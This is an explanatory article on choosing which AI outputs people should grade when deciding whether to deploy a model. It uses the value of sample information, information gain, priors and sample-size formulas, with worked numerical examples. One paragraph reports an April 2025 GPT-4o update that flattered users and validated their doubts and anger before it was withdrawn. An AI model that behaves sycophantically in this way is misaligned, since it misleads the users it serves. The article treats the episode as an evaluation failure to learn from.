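# Choosing which AI outputs people should grade when the grades decide whether to deploy a model

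## What human grading is for and why precision can be the wrong goal

Where many different outputs can be good, as in translation, summarising or answering open questions, researchers still check cheaper evaluation methods against the judgements of people who grade samples of a model's output. Human grading is slow and expensive, so a team about to release a model can afford to have only a small share of its outputs graded and must choose which. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) report in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* that most evaluators of text-generating models choose at random. A random sample gives a fair estimate of a model's average quality, but a team deciding whether to release the model may instead want the judgements most likely to improve that decision.

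Suppose a company runs an assistant, a chatbot built on a language model, and has trained a new version (the challenger) that might replace the current one (the incumbent). Engineers have run both on 5,000 user requests, and the budget covers 300 queries. A query is a request for a person, the grader, to judge one output or compare two. The grader's answer is the grade, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a preference.

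The number is so small because grading is expensive. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having professional linguists mark up 10,000 machine translations once at $48,920, or nearly $5 each. Fluent assessors without formal translation training cost about $6,500 to $6,900. Harder work costs more to grade. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, experts needed over an hour on average to grade each comparison.

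The cheap alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. Popov and colleagues paid between $20 and $385 to score 10,000 translations with a single call to the judge for each. LLM judges make errors. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Most teams can therefore afford a rough machine score for every output but a human grade for very few.

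### Three forms of deployment decision

Grades help a team answer one of three questions when deciding on deployment: whether a model meets a fixed minimum standard, whether a new model is better than the current one, or which of several candidates is best.

Statisticians worked out these forms for engineers who compare simulated designs, such as factory layouts. Goldsman and Nelson (1998), in *Statistical Screening, Selection, and Multiple Comparison Procedures in Computer Simulation*, distinguish selecting the best system from comparing systems with a standard, which may be known or unknown. A quality floor is a known standard because the number is already set. An incumbent is an unknown standard because its quality also has to be estimated, which uses up grades. Their example is an investor who will adopt a new strategy only if its expected return beats that of a government bond fund,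 and otherwise stays with the fund. In many deployment decisions, the incumbent likewise stays unless something beats it.

Real release policies mix the forms. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a review in which a candidate must meet a safety floor before the company runs a small A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) recommends treating accuracy as a floor and choosing between models on measures where the advantage is both large and statistically solid. One model in that study had the highest average accuracy, but its lead was not statistically significant.

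Some differences are too small to matter for any of these decisions. *Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) describes procedures in which the experimenter first specifies the smallest difference worth detecting. If the options differ by less than that, they fall within the "indifference zone", and either choice is acceptable. A team that would not care about a difference of one percentage point has no reason to collect the grades needed to distinguish 80.0% from 80.4%.

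### Beliefs, uncertainty and regret

Comparing ways to spend a grading budget requires a few tools from statistics, starting with priors and posteriors. A prior is the team's belief about some quantity before seeing the grades, and a posterior is its belief after updating on the grades with Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. If the team begins by treating every pass rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its prior average is 50%. After 8 of 10 randomly chosen outputs pass, its posterior average is 75%.

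Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, grades with a 75% pass rate have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The average of 300 random grades has a variance one three-hundredth as large, so it typically misses the true pass rate by about 2.5 percentage points. Estimate error is the expected squared gap between a model's estimated and true average quality. It equals the estimate's variance when the estimate has no systematic bias.

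Entropy measures uncertainty over a set of possibilities. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits, summed over the probability *p* of each possibility. If the challenger and the incumbent are equally likely to be the better version, the entropy is 1 bit; at 80–20 it is 0.72 bits. Information gain is the expected fall in entropy from seeing a grade. If a grader prefers the better version's output 80% of the time, one comparison moves a 50–50 belief to 80–20 in favor of the version the grader preferred, so the information gain is 0.28 bits.

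It matters which quantity the information gain is about, because a grade can carry a lot of information about the challenger's pass rate and none about whether the challenger is better than the incumbent. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) keep a running probability that each candidate model is the best one and request the label they expect to reduce the entropy of that distribution most.

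Regret is the payoff lost by not making the best decision. If the team deploys a version that passes 78% of requests when the other would have passed 80%, its regret is 2 percentage points, or 100 extra failures in 5,000 requests. If it deploys the better version, its regret is zero, even if it believed the two scores were 60% and 65%. Entropy can also be high when the possible regret is small. A team may be split 50–50 over which of two versions is better, which is a full bit of entropy, when their pass rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point and the wrong choice would lose almost nothing.

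### Grades that improve the estimate and leave the choice alone

If the two versions give the same answer to 4,000 of the 5,000 requests, a random sample of 300 will contain about 240 of those shared answers. Grading them gives a more precise estimate of how good the shared answers are, to within about 3 percentage points, but it cannot help the team choose between the versions because each grade counts equally for both. If the team used all 300 queries on the 1,000 requests where the answers differ, it would have five times as many grades that bear on the choice.

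Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, build this into PORTAL, a program that decides, as batches of images arrive, whether to keep an image classifier as it is or switch to an altered version. A label, here the correct class of an image, serves as the grade. When all the candidates predict the same class, the label gives them all the same result and so can't help choose between them. Agreement is harder to judge with free text, since two answers can differ in every word and be equally good. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, treat disagreement as a matter of degree: the less similar the responses of the plausible best models, the more likely a query is to distinguish them.

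A grade can also be useless because the decision is already settled. Suppose the team will deploy whichever version wins more comparisons, the challenger leads 40 to 20, and the remaining budget covers 15 more. Even if the challenger lost all 15, it would still win 40 to 35, so those comparisons would make the estimate of its win rate more precise without changing the decision.

PORTAL stops collecting labels when no sequence of labels within the budget could put another candidate ahead, or when the possible gain is less than the cost of another label. On one standard set of corrupted photographs, it used about 612 labels where a competing selection rule used 7,065, with almost the same accuracy (79.26% and 79.20%). Always using one strong alternative required no labels and was slightly more accurate than either, at 79.65%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most of the 7,065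 labels were unnecessary, but it provides no evidence that choosing batch by batch was worthwhile there.

The decision value of a query is the expected improvement in the decision's payoff from seeing the grade before deciding, which statisticians call the expected value of sample information. The same output can be worth grading for one decision but not for another. If the company also insists that any version it deploys must pass 70% of requests, the 240 shared answers matter again, because they stand for four-fifths of what users of either version would see. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies the same test to companies that divide work among several models, where better information about quality matters economically only if it changes a deployment valuable enough to justify the measurement. The missing information was worth roughly $35,000 in one of the paper's calculations.

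Precision still matters when a model's quality is close to a floor, because the decision then depends on a precise estimate. When two versions are nearly level, the team needs a precise estimate of the difference between them, but not of either score. A company that wants to publish a score, or track quality from month to month, has a use for the score itself. It should be wary of using a sample chosen for a decision, because 300 grades taken only from requests where the versions disagree give very little information about average quality on all 5,000.

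### Training, measuring and deciding

Research on choosing what to label has three branches with superficially similar methods. Active learning is for training a model, active testing is for measuring a model's performance, and active model selection is for finding the best of several models. Active model selection is the closest to a deployment decision.

How useful an output is to grade depends on what the grade is for. Suppose both versions of the assistant get a tax question wrong in exactly the same words. The output is useful for training, since a corrected answer could teach the next version something. For measuring performance, it counts against both versions, and a human grade is especially valuable if the LLM judge tends to mark such answers as correct. It doesn't help in choosing between the two versions, because their answers are identical.

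Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) state the measuring aim clearly in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. They want an unbiased, low-variance estimate of the average rating that an expensive rater, such as a person, would give, at the lowest total cost. In their method, a cheap rater such as an LLM judge scores every output, and the expensive rater is more likely to see an output when the cheap rater's expected error on it is larger. The method doesn't consider whether two candidate models disagree on that output, nor should it when the goal is to estimate an average rating.

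A team could also use a measuring method to choose a model, by measuring every candidate and deploying the one with the highest score. With enough grades, this would settle any choice, but it takes a lot of them. Kay and colleagues found that running active testing on all the candidates at once needed far more labels than methods designed to pick the best model, partly because its estimates vary widely when there are few labels. A team with 300 queries will use them all while the estimates are still that unstable.

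A single grade can sometimes serve two aims. Zhang and colleagues use their labels first to choose a classifier for the current batch and then to train better candidates for later batches. The order matters because once a team has trained a candidate on a graded output, that output is no longer fair evidence of how good the candidate is.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can prove, under certain assumptions, that a rule for choosing queries is best or that further grades are worthless. The guarantee behind PORTAL's stopping rule, for example, requires the labelled images to resemble those the chosen classifier will run on. A team cannot learn from the proof whether its own data meet this condition.

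In experiments with simulated experts, a program answers the queries according to a formula for how people judge. Researchers can run thousands of trials and know the right decision in each, so they can measure regret exactly. The results apply to people only to the extent that their judgments follow the formula.

A replay takes labels that have already been collected, hides them, and reveals only the ones a method selects. Durmazkeser and colleagues drew 1,000 random pools of questions from each of their datasets and checked how soon each method found the model that was best on the whole pool. Replays use real model outputs, and they let researchers measure regret exactly. A team in the middle of a launch can't do that because it never sees the grades it didn't collect. The weakness of replays is that they treat the stored labels as the truth. In this study, the labels were scores against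 a stored reference answer, and no person judged the outputs.

Studies of human graders measure what simulations and replays assume, such as how often two experts agree, how long a grade takes and what it costs. These studies seldom report what decision the grades led to.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why agreement between an LLM judge and human graders on single outputs, or between a benchmark and human preferences across models, is not enough to decide whether to ship. The team also needs to know whether changes that raise the evaluation score improve what happens to users, and only past launches for which it measured both can show that. But once a team ships on evaluation scores alone, it stops running the A/B tests that would reveal a mistake, unless it still sends a random share of its launches to a test.

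In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o after good evaluation results and a favourable A/B test, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The update flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later called the launch the wrong decision. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations had tracked sycophancy, so more precise scores on them would not have measured the fault. This launch shows that the process failed once, but it can't show how often such failures happen.

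## How to calculate what one more grade is worth to the decision

A grade is worth something to a deployment decision only if at least one possible grade would change the team's decision. The team can calculate how much a grade is worth before asking the grader. It lists the grades it might receive, works out what it would do after each, and averages the payoffs, weighting each by how likely that grade is.

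Suppose the team thinks there is a 70% chance that the challenger would give 4 more good answers per hundred requests than the incumbent, and a 30% chance that it would give 6 fewer. The expected gain from replacing the incumbent is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 good answer per hundred requests. The gain from keeping the incumbent is 0, so without more evidence the team would replace it.

Before deciding, the team can have a grader compare the two versions' outputs on one request. Graders prefer the better version's output 80% of the time, so the probability that the grader will prefer the challenger is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. In that case, the team becomes 90% confident that the challenger is better and expects replacing the incumbent to give 3.03 more good answers per hundred requests. If the grader prefers the incumbent, confidence in the challenger drops to 37%. Replacing the incumbent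 would then lose 2.3 good answers per hundred on average, so the team keeps it and gains nothing. The average gain with the grade is 0.62 × 3.03, or 1.88, compared with 1 without it. The decision value of the query is the difference, 0.88 good answers per hundred requests.

For any set of possible decisions *d* and possible grades *y*, the calculation is:

- payoff of the best choice now = max over *d* of E[payoff of *d*]
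- payoff of the best choice after the grade = E over *y* of (max over *d* of E[payoff of *d* given *y*])
- net value of the query = payoff after the grade − payoff now − cost of the grade

E is an average weighted by the team's own probabilities. After the grade, the team picks the best decision separately for each *y* and only then averages.

To subtract the cost of a grade from its payoff, the team has to put both in the same unit. If the company expects a million requests before its next version and would pay one cent for each extra good answer, a gain of 0.88 good answers per hundred requests is worth $88, and a $5 grade has a net value of $83. The unit doesn't have to be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, describe a clinic director who counts patients cured, both when choosing between two drugs and when working out how many cures would be lost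 to further trials of the new one.

The same calculation gives the value of perfect information when the truth replaces the grade. If the team could learn which version is better, it would gain 4 per hundred with probability 70% and otherwise keep the incumbent, for an average gain of 2.8. The team already expects to gain 1 by deciding now, so perfect information would add 1.8. This is also the expected regret of deciding now, since the team has a 30% chance of making a mistake that loses 6.

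No grading plan can be worth more than knowing the truth, which is worth $180 here, because a team that has seen only some grades must still make one choice for all the situations those grades leave open. Buying more than 36 grades at $5 each would therefore cost more than they are worth, however the team picks them. Before costs, a grade is never worth less than zero, because the team can ignore it.

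Most methods for choosing which outputs to grade derive from one of two theories, which can lead to opposite choices about the same outputs. The first comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which built on Claude Shannon's work on entropy to measure how much an experiment is expected to teach. Lindley applied the measure to designing experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The second comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer, who in 1961 worked out the value of sample information for business decisions, with formulas and tables for the common cases. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gave the subject its usual name.

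### Three strata and one grade

Engineers have sorted the assistant's requests into three strata, which are groups of outputs they treat alike when allocating grades. A grade is now a score from 0 to 1.

Stratum 1 has 60% of the traffic. Both versions answer these requests alike, and the team's belief about the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.2. Stratum 2 has 30% of the traffic. The team expects the challenger to be better by 0.05 on these requests, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Stratum 3 has the remaining 10%, the hard requests. The team expects the challenger to be worse by 0.10 on these but is very unsure, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The team already knows the incumbent's quality on strata 2 and 3 from long use, so it needs to grade only the challenger there. Each grade has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and all the beliefs are normally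 distributed.

The challenger's expected advantage, weighted by traffic, is 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.005. The team would replace the incumbent, but the margin is small.

For one grade from stratum 3, the prior variance is 0.09 and the noise variance is 0.04, so Bayes's rule moves the team's estimate 0.09/0.13, or 69%, of the way from its prior mean to the observed result. If the challenger scores 0.40 below the incumbent's known level, the estimate for the stratum falls from −0.10 to −0.31. The overall advantage then falls from 0.005 to −0.016, and the team keeps the incumbent. Any score more than about 0.17 below the incumbent's level would lead to the same decision, and the team should expect such a score 42% of the time.

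To average over every possible score, the team needs to know how far the grade is likely to move the overall estimate. Call the standard deviation of that movement *s*. It equals the stratum's share of traffic, times the prior standard deviation, times the square root of the fraction that the estimate moves:

- stratum 2: *s* = 0.3 × 0.1 × √0.20 = 0.0134
- stratum 3: *s* = 0.1 × 0.3 × √0.69 = 0.0250

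With two options and payoffs proportional to quality, Raiffa and Schlaifer's formula for the decision value is *s* × [φ(*u*) − *u* × Φ(−*u*)], where *u* is the size of the current expected advantage divided by *s*. φ(*u*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *u*, and Φ(−*u*) is the area under the curve to the left of −*u*, which is the chance that the grade reverses the decision. For stratum 3, *u* is 0.005/0.0250, or 0.20, and the decision value is about 0.0077. For stratum 2, *u* is 0.37 and the value is about 0.0032. For stratum 1, the value is zero because any score there affects both versions equally.

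If the choice affects a million requests, each good answer is worth a cent, and one point of average quality counts as one good answer per request, these values come to $77, $32 and $0. If a grade costs $5, the team should buy its first one from the stratum with the least traffic. Perfect information about both strata is worth 0.0145, or $145, so the team should never buy more than 29 grades. Its budget of 300 grades would make sense only if the choice affected far more requests, or more valuable ones.

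Learning the exact truth about stratum 2 would be worth 0.0096, the same as for stratum 3, because share times standard deviation is 0.03 in both. But a single grade from stratum 3 is worth more than twice as much as one from stratum 2, because it removes 69% of the uncertainty in its stratum, compared with 20%. Ranking strata only by how much is at stake in each would miss this difference.

A team that wanted the most precise estimate of the challenger's overall quality would grade an output from stratum 1 first. That grade cuts the expected squared error from 0.0162 to 0.0090. A grade from stratum 3 cuts it only to 0.0156, and one from stratum 2 barely changes it.

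Suppose instead that there is no incumbent, and the company must either launch the assistant or leave the work to its staff, whose average quality it knows exactly. The payoff of launching is the assistant's quality minus the staff's, which the team again expects to be 0.005. The team's beliefs about the three strata are unchanged, and a grade from stratum 2 or 3 has the same value as before. But the quality of stratum 1 no longer cancels out. A grade there has an *s* of 0.6 × 0.2 × √0.5, or 0.085, and a decision value of about 0.031, four times that of stratum 3, so stratum 1 now ranks first.

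### When looking one grade ahead fails

So far the team has valued one grade as if it had to decide whether to deploy the model immediately after receiving that grade. This shortcut can lead the team to stop grading too early.

Suppose grades are pass or fail, the floor is a pass rate of 80%, and the team's belief about the pass rate is a Beta(7,3) distribution. A team would hold this belief if it started by treating all pass rates as equally likely and then saw 6 passes and 2 fails. The mean is 7/10. Each new pass adds one to the first number and each fail adds one to the second, so one more pass would raise the mean to 8/11, or 73%, which is still below the floor. A fail would lower the mean. Neither grade would change the decision to hold the model back, so the decision value of one more grade is zero, and a team that looked only one grade ahead would stop grading.

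Six passes in a row would raise the mean to 13/16, or 81.25%, and the team would release the model. The probability of six passes is (7 × 8 × 9 × 10 × 11 × 12)/(10 × 11 × 12 × 13 × 14 × 15), or 0.185. The expected gain over the 80% floor would then be 0.0125, so a batch of six grades is worth 0.185 × 0.0125, or about 0.0023. Five grades would be worth nothing, because even five passes would only bring the mean to exactly 80%. Eight grades are worth 0.0041 and twenty are worth 0.0085. No number of grades can be worth more than 0.0161, the value of perfect information.

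In this example, six grades are worth buying one at a time but not as a fixed batch. With a million requests at a cent each, the 0.0023 gain from six grades is worth $23. A batch of six costs $30 at $5 a grade, so the team loses about $7. But a single fail among the six rules out a release, so the team can grade one output at a time and stop at the first fail. It then buys 3.1 grades on average, for under $16, and has the same chance of reaching six passes, so it gains about $7.

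Raiffa and Schlaifer found a related pattern with normally distributed observations. If the prior rates the two options equally, each observation adds less value than the one before. If the prior clearly favors one option, a very small sample is unlikely to reverse that preference, so the value of the sample rises slowly at first, then faster, and finally levels off near the ceiling. With pass-or-fail grades, the first few grades can add no value, because one pass can shift the team's estimate by only a limited amount, which may not be enough to change the decision.

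Looking one step ahead is still common. Hu and Mussmann (2025) study which data to label when training a classifier. In *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, they note that the vast majority of Bayesian methods choose each batch as if it were the last, because planning a long sequence of choices is too complex. Their method fills a batch one point at a time. It uses the current model to generate plausible labels for the points already in the batch, updates on them, then picks the best point to add. This keeps the batch from filling with near-duplicates.

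It would not by itself help a team that scored queries by decision value in the Beta(7,3) case, because the first five added grades would all score zero. If there were several strata, the team would have no basis for choosing among them. The team has to value whole batches, or at least check whether any run of grades still within its budget would change the decision, as PORTAL's stopping rule does.

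### Four things a query could aim at

A team might choose each query to reduce estimate error, gain information about a model's quality, gain information about which choice is best, or maximize decision value. The table gives all four results for one grade in the three-stratum example, where the team is deciding whether to replace the incumbent.

| One grade from | Cut in estimate error of the challenger's quality | Information gain about the challenger's quality | Information gain about which version is better | Decision value |
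|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum 1 (60% of traffic) | 0.0072 | 0.42 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Stratum 2 (30%) | 0.0002 | 0.01 bits | 0.05 bits | 0.0032 |
| Stratum 3 (10%) | 0.0006 | 0.03 bits | 0.18 bits | 0.0077 |

A team would grade stratum 1 if it used either of the first two targets, which concern the challenger's own score, and stratum 3 if it used either of the other two, which compare the versions.

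The first target is fairly easy to fix. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove that the variance of the movement in an estimate, *s*² in the notation above, equals the expected fall in the variance of the team's belief. So with two versions, equal grading costs and normally distributed beliefs, the grade that most reduces the error in the estimated *difference* between the versions also has the highest decision value. A team can therefore rank the strata correctly without writing down a payoff, by ranking them on how much a grade would reduce that error, but it can't tell from the variance alone when to stop grading.

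*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial on making predictions for use in decisions, gives an example in which the repair has to go further. A driver chooses between a road with a fixed cost of 1 and another whose cost depends on conditions, represented by a number from 0 to 8. The true switching point is near conditions of 1. A line that fits all the data well puts it at 4, while a line that fits much worse puts it in the right place. More observations from conditions above 4 would mainly improve cost predictions where the better road is already clear. Liu recommends collecting data between 0 and 2 instead. For a team that can send some kinds of request to the challenger and the rest to the incumbent, the equivalent is to grade the kinds on which the two models are close enough for the choice to be in doubt.

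The third target is information gain about which choice is best. Kay and colleagues use it to pick among candidate models. It does not account for the size of the difference between the options.

For that reason, a team using it can waste grades on near-ties. Suppose a company has three candidate models. Models A and B differ by 0.001 in quality, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Model C is probably worse than both but has a 5% chance of being 0.20 better. The company can run only one round of grading, which would show either which of A and B is better or whether C is 0.20 better.

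Settling whether A or B is better removes 0.95 bits of uncertainty about which model is best, while settling the question about C removes 0.29 bits. A company choosing by information gain would therefore compare A with B, but the expected benefit of that comparison is at most 0.0005, half the difference between the two models. Checking C offers a 5% chance of gaining 0.20, so its expected benefit is 0.01, twenty times as much.

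Even with only two versions, the two targets can favor different strata when grades differ in price. Suppose stratum 3 needs domain experts, who charge three times as much as the graders for stratum 2. A dollar spent on stratum 3 still provides more information about which version is better, but a dollar spent on stratum 2 now has the higher decision value.

Information gain has the advantage of requiring only probabilities, not payoffs. It can also be positive when decision value is zero. In the Beta(7,3) case, for example, a single grade provides 0.035 bits of information about whether the pass rate exceeds 80%. A team could therefore use information gain to choose among queries whose one-step decision values are all zero, and so avoid stopping too early.

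Information gain is exactly the right target for one kind of decision, in which a forecaster announces a probability for each possible label and is penalized by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. Hu and Mussmann show that under this penalty, the best point to label is the one that provides the most information about the labels to be predicted. A company releasing a model has a different loss, which is the difference in quality between the model it ran and the one it should have run.

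No fixed measure of information can replace the payoffs in every case. When one grade is a noisier copy of another, the less noisy one is worth at least as much for any decision, as the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. But a grade from stratum 1 is not a noisy copy of a grade from stratum 3, so which is worth more depends on what the team is deciding.

### When a wrong release costs more than a wrong delay

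The calculation so far counts a point of quality lost by releasing a bad model the same as a point lost by holding back a good one. Often the bad release is much worse, because it may harm users and force a public withdrawal, while a wrong delay means a few more weeks with the old version.

Suppose the team is 80% sure that the challenger is better, and a grader would prefer the better version's output 80% of the time. Suppose also that releasing a worse challenger and holding back a better one would each cost $50,000. Without another grade, the team would release the challenger, with an expected loss of 20% of $50,000, or $10,000. If the grader prefers the challenger, the team releases it with more confidence. If the grader prefers the incumbent, the team's confidence in the challenger falls to 50%, and releasing it is still no worse than waiting. Neither result gives the team a reason to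 change its decision, so the grade's decision value is zero.

If a wrong release instead costs $90,000 and a wrong delay $10,000, the team should release only if the probability that the challenger is better exceeds 90,000/(90,000 + 10,000), or 90%. At 80%, the team holds the release, with an expected loss of 80% of $10,000, or $8,000. If the grader prefers the challenger, the probability rises to 94% and the team releases. Averaged over both possible answers, the expected loss falls to $5,200, so the same grade is now worth $2,800. Its information gain about which version is better is 0.18 bits in both cases, because that calculation doesn't include the costs of the mistakes.

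Unequal costs move the point at which the team would change its mind, and the valuable grades are those that could move its belief past that point. In an example from Raiffa and Schlaifer, a factory can send a lot of 1,000 parts straight to assembly or inspect every part first. A defective part costs 1.00 if it reaches assembly and 0.40 if inspection catches it, and inspecting the lot costs 20. Inspection pays when the share of defective parts exceeds 20/(0.60 × 1,000), or 3.3%. If a defect in assembly cost 2.40 instead, the break-even point would fall to 1%. For a lot thought to have about 3% defective parts, the decision would no longer be close and would fairly clearly favor inspection, so further sampling to estimate the defect rate would be much less valuable.

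Sometimes decision-makers account for the drawbacks of switching by requiring a minimum advantage. Raiffa and Schlaifer's clinic director might refuse a new drug with unpleasant side effects unless its cure rate beat the old one's by a set amount. If the company in the three-stratum example required an advantage of 0.05 before switching models, the challenger would be expected to fall short by 0.045. The value of a grade from stratum 3 would fall from 0.0077 to about 0.0004, and a grade from stratum 2 would be worth practically nothing. The team would hold the challenger back and could save most of its grading budget.

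Grading also delays the decision. If the challenger is probably better, each week of waiting for grades probably delays a good release by a week, and the team should add the loss from that delay to what it pays the graders.

### How far the answer depends on the prior

The team supplied every belief and payoff in these calculations, and other numbers would have given other answers. Raiffa and Schlaifer accept this, but write that reasonable priors often lead to the same choice once a sample has been collected. Whether to sample, and how much, depends critically on the prior if the team can take only one sample or pays a substantial fixed cost for each round.

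In the three-stratum example, the advice to grade stratum 3 before stratum 2 is less robust than the rest. It depends on the standard deviation for stratum 3, which reflects how unsure the team thinks it should be, and that is hard to guess. If the standard deviation were 0.15 instead of 0.3, a grade from stratum 3 would be worth 0.0016, half as much as a grade from stratum 2, and the order would reverse. The two grades are worth the same when it is about 0.19.

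In this model, the order of the strata depends on how uncertain each one is, and the expected advantage affects only whether grading is worth paying for. If the team expected the challenger to lead by 0.15 in stratum 2 instead of 0.05, the overall expected advantage would be 0.035, and a grade from stratum 3 would be worth 0.0009 instead of 0.0077. It would still be worth more than a grade from stratum 2. Under any prior, a grade from stratum 1 is worthless for deciding whether to replace the incumbent, provided the two versions do answer alike there.

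Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that every prior makes assumptions, even a very broad one. A prior spread evenly over failure rates is very uneven over the number of requests per failure, and neither scale is more natural than the other. A very broad prior on the difference between two versions is also a strong assumption, because it implies that the versions are probably far apart and that a handful of grades will reveal the better one.

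The choice of prior matters most when failures are rare. Suppose people grade 300 answers and find none dangerous. Raiffa and Schlaifer compare three priors for this kind of result. The first treats all failure rates as equally likely, and after 300 clean grades it gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 302. The second heavily favors rates close to 0% or 100%, and gives about 1 in 30,000. The third puts nearly all its weight on exactly 0% or exactly 100%, and gives about 1 in 2.3 million. A company that could tolerate one dangerous answer in 10,000 would hold the model back under the first prior and release it under the other two. If one of the 300 answers had been dangerous, the three estimates would have been within a factor of about two of each other.

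This limits the method, but it also limits rules that have no explicit prior. A team that always grades 300 random outputs, or releases whenever a result reaches the 5% significance level, has also decided how much evidence the stakes require, without saying why. Raiffa and Schlaifer complain that most users of statistics regard the customary 5% and 95% cut-offs with "superstitious awe".

A team can check its prior by imagining possible results and asking whether it would believe the conclusions that follow. If the prior implies that the team would still be confident in the model after eight fails in the next ten grades, but nobody on the team would be, the prior is too narrow. The team can also repeat the calculation over the range of priors and costs that its members would defend. If stratum 3 ranks first throughout that range, they don't need to agree on the exact numbers. If the order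 changes, as it does here at a standard deviation of 0.19, grading a few outputs from each stratum is a sensible way to begin.

Trying different priors doesn't help if the statistical model behind them is wrong. In *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some condition shifts between the experiment and the use of its results. In simulations with three options, methods that selected observations to identify the best option could quickly give high confidence to a choice that a modest shift would overturn. Their alternative selects observations that help identify the option with the best worst case over a range of shifts, and it did better both on average and in the worst cases. But they tested it on the kind of shift it assumes, and the user has to specify in advance which conditions might change and by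 how much.

The three-stratum decision is fragile in this sense. If 5% of all traffic moved from stratum 1 to the hard requests of stratum 3, the challenger's expected advantage would disappear. The formula doesn't account for this risk because it assumes the traffic shares are known. It also assumes the noise in each grade is independent, so a bias shared by graders would make the team more confident than it should be. In this example, a forecast of next month's traffic could be worth more than another grade.

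## How many grades a reliable decision needs

A team that trusts its prior can calculate when more grading stops being worth the price. Otherwise, it can ask how many grades it needs to be fairly sure of picking the better version. With two versions, that number depends on how much they differ in quality and how much the results vary from one request to the next.

### Two versions

Suppose a grader compares both versions' answers to a request and gives a score of +1 if they prefer the challenger's answer, −1 if they prefer the incumbent's, and 0 for a tie. The average score over all traffic is the quality gap, δ. If one score has variance σ², the average of *n* random comparisons typically misses δ by σ/√*n*, the standard error.

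The usual test declares a difference when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time if the versions are equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the team needs δ to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that mark, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ/√*n* and solving for *n* gives:

- *n* = 7.85 × σ²/δ²

Halving the gap quadruples the number of grades, while halving the variance only halves it.

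In the running example, the two versions answer 1,000 of the 5,000 requests differently. Suppose graders would prefer the challenger's answer on 300 of these, prefer the incumbent's on 200 and call the other 500 ties. Across all traffic, the gap is 2 percentage points and the variance is just under 0.10, so a random sample needs about 1,950 comparisons. Among only the requests with different answers, the gap is 10 points and the variance is 0.49, so a random sample needs about 385. The sample can be smaller because leaving out requests with identical answers multiplies the squared gap by 25 but the variance by only about five.

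Both numbers exceed the budget of 300. But requiring a significant result is stricter than requiring a correct choice. If the team deployed whichever version was ahead after 300 comparisons, it would choose the challenger about 86% of the time with random requests, and 99% of the time with requests where the answers differ. Requiring significance protects the incumbent from being replaced by luck, which makes sense if switching is expensive. Otherwise, it mostly delays good releases.

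The formula assumes that both versions answer the same requests. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compares two models that are right 65% and 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. Telling them apart takes 1,028 questions if both answer the same ones, but about 1,470 per model if each answers its own random set. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the paired formula required fewer questions by a median factor of 2.15. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) reports the same advantage for human grades, with unpaired designs having higher variance in nearly all the cases tested.

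Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in accounting for pairing. Three of five common formulas and calculators return a sample size for one model at a time, and a user who multiplies that figure by one minus the correlation gets 515 instead of the correct 1,028.

Sometimes the team hopes to find no difference, for example when the challenger is a compressed version that costs less to run. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, because the sample may be too small to detect one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates how many questions a team needs to show that two models are within 2 points of each other. The number depends on how often the models' results differ, not on how hard the questions are. The team needs 2,164 questions for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which compression typically changed 14% of results, and 749 for GPQA, a harder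 test on which it changed about 5%.

Singh presents these as the numbers for an 80% chance of success. That is correct if the team only has to show that the compressed model is not more than 2 points worse. Showing that it is within 2 points in both directions requires passing two tests, and 2,164 questions give only about a 60% chance of passing both. The team would need about 3,000 questions for an 80% chance.

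### Sampling to tell two models apart

Sampling only where answers differ is a special case of a general rule. In *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2012) derived the selection probabilities that give a test the best chance of detecting a real difference between a baseline and a challenger. They first proved that, with large samples, maximizing this chance is the same as minimizing the variance of the estimated difference.

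Let *p*(*x*) be an output's share of traffic and *q*(*x*) the probability of selecting it. Each grade gets a weight of *p*/*q* to correct for the selective sampling. The variance is then proportional to the sum of *p*(*x*)² × *c*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *c*(*x*) is the expected squared distance between the models' difference on that output and their overall gap. The probabilities that make this sum smallest are:

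- *q*(*x*) proportional to *p*(*x*) × √*c*(*x*)

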